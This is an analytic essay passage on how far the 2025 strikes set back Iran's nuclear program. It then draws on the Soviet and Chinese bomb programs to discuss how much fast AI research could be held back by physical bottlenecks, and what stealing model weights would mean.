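Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June. Its first targets included the Natanz enrichment plant and more than a dozen leading nuclear scientists, whom it killed (Davenport 2025, *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*). On 21 June the United States struck Natanz, the deeply buried enrichment plant at Fordow, and the Isfahan complex, where Iran converted uranium and stored at least some of its enriched stock.

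President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the program. Other officials gave very different estimates:

| Source | Date | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency | June 2025 | Setback to the program | "Maybe a few months" |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | June 2025 | Setback to building weapons | "Many years" |
| Tulsi Gabbard, US intelligence director | June 2025 | Rebuilding the three sites | "Years" |
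| Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | June 2025 | Resuming enrichment | A "matter of months" |
| Pentagon | July 2025 | Setback to the program | One to two years |

Politics probably explains some of this range, since the governments that ordered the strikes gave the longer estimates. But the officials were also answering different questions. Iran could need years to rebuild Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan as they were, but only months to start a small number of centrifuges elsewhere. *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, calls the damage significant when measured by the time Iran would need to get back to where it had been.

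A later estimate is more useful because it compares how long Iran would need to build a weapon before and after the June 2025 strikes. Slattery, Landay and Banco of Reuters reported these American intelligence assessments in May 2026. As JNS (2026) relays the figures, Iran would have needed three to six months before the strikes, and about nine to 12 months after them. By this estimate, one of the heaviest attacks ever made on a nuclear program added about six months.

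Iran's short recovery time reflects the material it kept as well as its knowledge. The IAEA estimates that Iran has 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade comes before it reaches 60 percent, and this stock represents years of output from plants that no longer run. Iran may have saved machines too. In July 2026 Ynet relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that Iran had moved thousands of centrifuges into a mountain near Natanz after the June 2025 war.

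An older American estimate isolates the effect of knowledge better. The 2015 nuclear agreement limited Iran's centrifuges and uranium so that Iran would need at least a year to make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. Iran later broke the limits and ran more advanced centrifuges. The Congressional Research Service reports that, according to State Department officials, returning to the agreement would have lengthened the time again, but to less than a year. Iran would have kept what it learned from operating the advanced centrifuges even if it gave them up. The officials did not say how much less than a year, so the size of the effect is unknown.

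The critical path also helps explain why bombing enrichment plants might delay a bomb so little. In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran needed "probably less than one week" to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Building the weapon itself would have taken much longer. In 2022 a State Department official estimated about a year, allowing for gaps in Iranian knowledge, and in 2023 General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, estimated several months. If the weapon needed four months and the uranium one week, bombing could have delayed the uranium by more than three months without delaying the bomb.

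Before the strikes, Iran was therefore in the opposite position to the Soviet Union in 1949, which had a bomb design before it had enough plutonium. IAEA reports indicate that Iran has neither a viable weapon design nor a suitable detonation system, and it may lack experience in making uranium metal. The loss of a dozen specialists could matter more in this work than in enrichment, where many more people have the skills. The destruction of Isfahan's uranium metal plant, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio stressed in June 2025, could have a similar effect. The published estimates do not show how much of the six added months came from the deaths and how much from the loss of the metal plant or centrifuges.

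### Iran in late 2026

Satellite images from July 2025 showed crews clearing roads and stabilizing buildings at Isfahan. CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program* found no significant effort to rebuild the sites that American aircraft had struck. Gabbard told the Senate in written testimony in March 2026 that Iran had made no attempt since the previous June to restore its ability to enrich, according to Arab News' *Iran was not rebuilding nuclear enrichment, US intelligence finds*. The intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment says that Iran was "intending to try to recover" from the damage. Both can be true, since Iran may have intended to rebuild but not yet started.

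By then a second war had begun with American and Israeli attacks on 28 February 2026. These mainly hit conventional military targets, although Israel also struck several important nuclear sites. Two months of war did not change the American estimate of how long Iran would need to build a weapon. That estimate had not shortened in the ten months since the first strikes, which suggests that Iran had made little progress toward a bomb in that time.

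In June 2026 the two governments signed a memorandum in which Iran reaffirmed that it would not develop nuclear weapons. But the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026) reports that the two countries traded limited strikes again in September.

American and Iranian officials have both said in 2026 that Iran has not resumed enrichment. Grossi's "matter of months" has long passed, but he was describing what Iran could do. Events so far don't show whether Iran held back because it expected more bombing, because it wanted an agreement, or because the damage was worse than he thought.

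Most analysts still think the program could recover. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) quotes Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations as saying that Iran's nuclear capability "is largely still there." Ephraim Asculai, an Israeli nuclear expert interviewed in Cohen's *The threat from Isfahan* (2026), thinks the strikes delayed Iran significantly but left it able to rebuild. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* adds that the attacks may have made Iran want a bomb more, to deter further attacks. If so, the strikes could shorten the time to a weapon even though they destroyed plants, because Iran's leaders had not previously ordered a weapon.

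Nobody outside Iran knows the state of the uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security estimates that between 265 and 287 kilograms of the uranium enriched to 60 percent may be buried at Isfahan, with up to 80 at Fordow and the rest probably at Natanz. Iran's foreign minister said in March 2026 that the material was under rubble and that Iran had no plan to recover it. American intelligence agencies reportedly think Iranians can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening.

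On 12 June 2025, one day before the first attack, Iran also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA had planned to visit the next day, but inspectors have never seen the plant. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report of 13 November 2026 in which the agency admits that it does not know exactly where the plant is, what condition it is in, or whether it contains nuclear material.

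Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in June 2025. *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (Israel National News, 19 November 2026) reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany were demanding that Iran restore access. Grossi said that week that Iran now ties the inspectors' return to a wider agreement (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026).

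## What the cases say about AI and physical bottlenecks

The air strikes on Iran destroyed plants but left most of the knowledge. Writers on artificial intelligence are often interested in the reverse case, where expert thinking becomes cheap and fast while mines, factories and laboratories stay as they are. Many turn to nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that do so. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats nuclear strategy as a precedent for handling AI that is vastly better than people at almost all mental work.

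The follower programs offer a narrower comparison with AI. Spies gave Soviet designers answers that others had spent years finding, much as a very fast-thinking AI might have, but the designers still had to wait for plutonium.

### Insight, grind and the returns to intelligence

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, looks to the wartime programs for hints about how AI and other powerful technologies may develop. He divides the work into "insight," in which talented people can make sudden progress, and "grind," which takes a lot of money and less-skilled labor. Scientific work accounted for only 8 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost. Ord thinks this figure understates how hard the science was, because no country could have found many more elite scientists during the war, whatever it paid.

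He also expects, based on the spies' success, that an AI developer's key ideas would leak between about two months and two years after each breakthrough, even if its security were as tight as that of Los Alamos. A leading developer therefore can't count on building a powerful system first and then using its lead to make the system safe, so safety research has to happen during development.

Ord's range covers only the time that ideas took to reach Moscow. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the implosion bomb by the end of 1945 and needed almost four more years to test one. A leak puts a rival just behind the leader only if the rival already has the means to use the leaked information. Ord's advice may still be sound, because an AI company with plenty of computers could use a stolen idea much faster than the Soviet Union could.

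In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He doubts both that such AI would transform the world within days and that it would add very little.

Economists ask how much one more worker or machine would add to output, and Amodei proposes asking the same about intelligence. More pilots add little to an air force that is short of planes. Similarly, he writes, more intelligence may add little where the outside world is slow, data are missing, a system is too chaotic to predict, people and institutions resist, or the goal is physically impossible. He expects these limits to hold AI back a great deal at first, but he also expects AI to find ways around many of them over time.

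Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, turns Amodei's question into a mathematical model. Research consists of many tasks, and progress depends on a kind of average of how well researchers do all of them. In the version that Jones considers typical, the average is a harmonic mean, which the weakest tasks dominate. If two tasks matter equally and one becomes infinitely productive, the average only doubles. If AI becomes infinitely good at some tasks, the largest possible gain is:

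speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of spending on the remaining tasks)²

People's pay accounts for about two thirds of research spending, and equipment, materials and buildings for the rest. Jones's examples start from there:

| What AI does infinitely well | Share of spending on other tasks | Largest speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half of the non-human tasks | 5/6 | 1.44 times |
| All of the non-human tasks | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
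| All of those and a quarter of the human tasks | 1/2 | 4 times |
| All of those and 90 percent of the human tasks | 1/15 | 225 times |

The number of tasks AI can do therefore matters more than how well it does each one. Jones notes that his computer can finish a calculation in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy has not improved nearly as much.

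Because the model has a fixed list of tasks, it leaves out part of what Amodei has in mind, which is that a cleverer researcher might find a way to skip the slow tasks.

### Stolen answers as instant thinking

Spies probably saved the Soviet program one to two years. The first test came 48 months after Stalin's decree, so the program would have taken 60 to 72 months without the stolen information, which made it roughly 1.25 to 1.5 times as fast.

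Jones's formula gives a lower figure. Science accounted for 8 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost, and if that work had been instantaneous, the formula implies that the project would have run about 1.18 times as fast. This is probably an underestimate, because design cost little money but took a long time.

Faster design work could have saved the Soviet program little more than the one to two years it gained, as long as the plutonium plants stayed on the same schedule. KB-11, the Soviet weapons laboratory, solved its design problems about five months before it needed to. If its staff had finished in a week, they would have waited longer for the same plutonium.

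China would have gained less from fast thinking on its first atomic bomb. Even the sample bomb that Moscow promised but never sent could have saved at most nine months out of almost ten years. Fast thinking would have helped more with the hydrogen bomb, because the plants already existed and the designers mainly lacked an idea.

### Why the Soviet figure may be too high

The stolen design incorporated the results of other people's experiments. Los Alamos scientists had measured the materials, fired the explosives and tested a complete bomb in New Mexico. Someone who merely thought very fast would not have had those results.

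A Soviet theorist in 1945 could not have confirmed that the plutonium gun would fail, because he had no reactor-made plutonium to measure. Igor Tamm's hydrogen bomb theorists were about as strong as any could be, but they too needed American measurements to correct their figures for fusion. Both cases are examples of what Amodei means by a need for data.

A brilliant team without spies might still have designed an implosion bomb by 1949. But like the Livermore physicists of the 1960s, it would have had only calculations as evidence that the bomb would work, and a failed test would have delayed it by months.

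Better reasoning might not have persuaded the Soviet government either, since Kurchatov's had not persuaded it before Hiroshima. Ord compares a government's position before a bomb exists to that of a bidder in an auction where every bidder pays and a bid that is too low wins nothing. Proof that a bomb can be built removes much of the risk of paying for nothing. Advice from even a very intelligent adviser is a poor substitute for that proof if the ruler cannot judge the advice.

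### Why it may be too low

Stolen papers describe the route someone else took. A better thinker might have found a cheaper one. Ord's best example is the centrifuge, which American, British and Soviet teams all gave up on during the 1940s. Small groups made it work after the war, and it became about 50 times as efficient as other ways of enriching uranium. Ord finds that the improvements were fairly minor and used existing engineering techniques. He thinks the wartime teams in America and the Soviet Union settled on a basic design too early and then only tinkered with it.

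Amodei makes a similar argument about biology. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defense system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but they took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. He believes that many such discoveries remain to be made, and that enough talented researchers could make them ten times as fast.

Centrifuges could have saved the United States a lot of money, since enrichment took about 60 percent of the wartime bomb budget, but they might not have saved time. Even with stolen drawings, Pakistan needed about ten years to produce enough uranium for a bomb, because a cheaper method can still require thousands of precise machines.

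Reactors are a better example of thought replacing industry, because a few days' thought could remove the apparent need for an enrichment plant. In July 1939 Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard realized within days that a reactor would work better with its uranium in separate pieces than mixed evenly with the material that slows the neutrons. Soviet physicists considered only even mixtures, and in 1940 they concluded that a reactor would need enriched uranium, which they could not produce. According to Ord, they found the better arrangement almost immediately in 1943, after spies reported that the Americans and British were working on reactors that used ordinary uranium. German physicists did not try it until February 1945.

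Engineers also cannot ask a document about problems in their own designs. A good engineer might have predicted the compressor failures at the Sverdlovsk-44 enrichment plant from the Soviet drawings, but nobody could have predicted them from the American ones. An AI that checked each design and advised the workshops would be more like Nikolaus Riehl, the German chemist who helped make the Soviet Union's uranium metal, than like a document from Klaus Fuchs. China's delay after its Soviet engineers left suggests how valuable such help can be.

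Better foresight could occasionally have done harm. Ord suggests that if the Americans had known from the start how hard it would be to set off plutonium, they might have abandoned it, even though it eventually worked very well. Optimism also helped in Britain, where the MAUD Committee estimated in 1941 that a plant able to make ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million. The American plants cost more than 40 times as much, and an accurate estimate might have made it harder to get started.

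The Soviet figure seems a fair guide to what AI could add if it only did design work, but too low for AI that also helped choose the route and run the factories. Even with that broader help, new methods such as the centrifuge would have had little time to replace old ones, because the Soviet program lasted only four years.

### Where AI speeds up research now

AI companies are beginning to measure these effects on their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, completed 46 percent of the research jobs they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time when checking on training runs, the long computations that produce a new AI model, but failed 75 percent of the time when writing code for running finished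 models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day.

In Jones's model, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over about half of human research tasks and be almost infinitely productive at them. OpenAI's 46 percent does not mean it is close to automating half of research tasks, because the figure covers only jobs of one length that researchers chose to hand over. Agents' results are also uneven, and the tasks they do badly will hold up the rest.

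In laboratory sciences the slow step is more often physical. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to check the coming wave of AI-generated ideas. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that hypotheses will cost almost nothing while tests cost as much as ever. Without large investments, it says, the backlog will move "to the laboratory bench." KB-11 had a similar backlog while it waited for plutonium.

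*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) adds the qualification that AI can compare all the earlier results and choose a better next experiment. Suppose a project needs two months of thinking and eight months of tests. Making the thinking instantaneous cuts the project from ten months to eight, a speed-up of 1.25 times. If better choices also make half of the tests unnecessary, the project takes four months and runs 2.5 times as fast, and four of the six months saved come from skipped tests.

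*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points out that mathematicians and some computer scientists can search for answers and check them entirely by computation. Rapid progress in mathematics is therefore weak evidence about how fast AI could develop a drug or build a reactor. Apart from the figures OpenAI collected about its own products, most of this is reasoning about the near future rather than measurement.

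### Stealing a model

As in the nuclear cases, some AI developers lead and others follow, but what they can steal from each other is different. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which a computer has adjusted step by step during training. Training takes huge numbers of specialized chips, a great deal of electricity and a lot of data, but someone who copies the file gets the trained model without repeating that work. A nuclear program with stolen drawings of the Hanford reactors still had to produce its own plutonium.

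The closest nuclear equivalent to stealing an AI model's weights would be stealing a finished bomb that the thief could duplicate for almost nothing. Stealing weights could save a follower much more time than Fuchs saved the Soviet Union, because the follower would skip the industrial stage as well as the design.

The thief would still need chips and power to run the model. Amodei assumes that the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it. A thief with a hundredth as many chips could then run tens of thousands of copies, which would still be an enormous research staff, but the original owner could run a hundred times as many. The thief would also need engineers who can make a model run efficiently on the available machines, which is the kind of work that OpenAI's agents mostly failed at.

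A stolen model also goes out of date. Building the next one takes enough chips for training and people who know how to use them, so a group with only a stolen file and a rented data center would have to steal again. KB-11, by contrast, could replace its copy of the American bomb with a better design within about two years because it had its own physicists and a supply of plutonium.

Thieves can take methods as well as model weights. A new training technique may fit in a few sentences, like the idea behind the hydrogen bomb. Records of failed experiments are more like the process information that Fuchs supplied on gaseous diffusion. An experienced researcher's sense of which projects are worth trying is tacit knowledge, which a rival can get most easily by hiring the researcher.

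The value of a stolen method depends on what holds the follower back. If progress comes mainly from larger training runs, a stolen technique does little for a developer without chips, who is in roughly Stalin's position in 1945. A developer with plenty of chips is more like the Soviet Union in 1951, when it already had atomic bombs and a single idea could have brought its hydrogen bomb forward by about two years. Controls on chips and protection of secrets therefore reinforce each other. A follower short of chips has the most to gain from a method that needs fewer of them.

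A follower may not need to steal anything, because it can query a rival's public model and train its own model on the answers. Nuclear programs had only a weak equivalent. Fallout from a foreign test gave them a few clues about one explosion, whereas a follower in AI can query a public model as often as its owner permits. This saves less industrial work than stealing the weights, since the follower still has to train its own model.

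Releasing a product also shows every rival that it can be built. *Reflections on Making the Atomic Bomb* uses the bomb to argue that pauses in AI development probably make little long-term difference. It suggests that without the Manhattan Project, the bomb would have come several years later, and probably in several countries at about the same time. The Soviet case only partly supports this. Without the example of Hiroshima, Stalin might have waited longer to commit himself, so an American pause could also have slowed the Soviet program.
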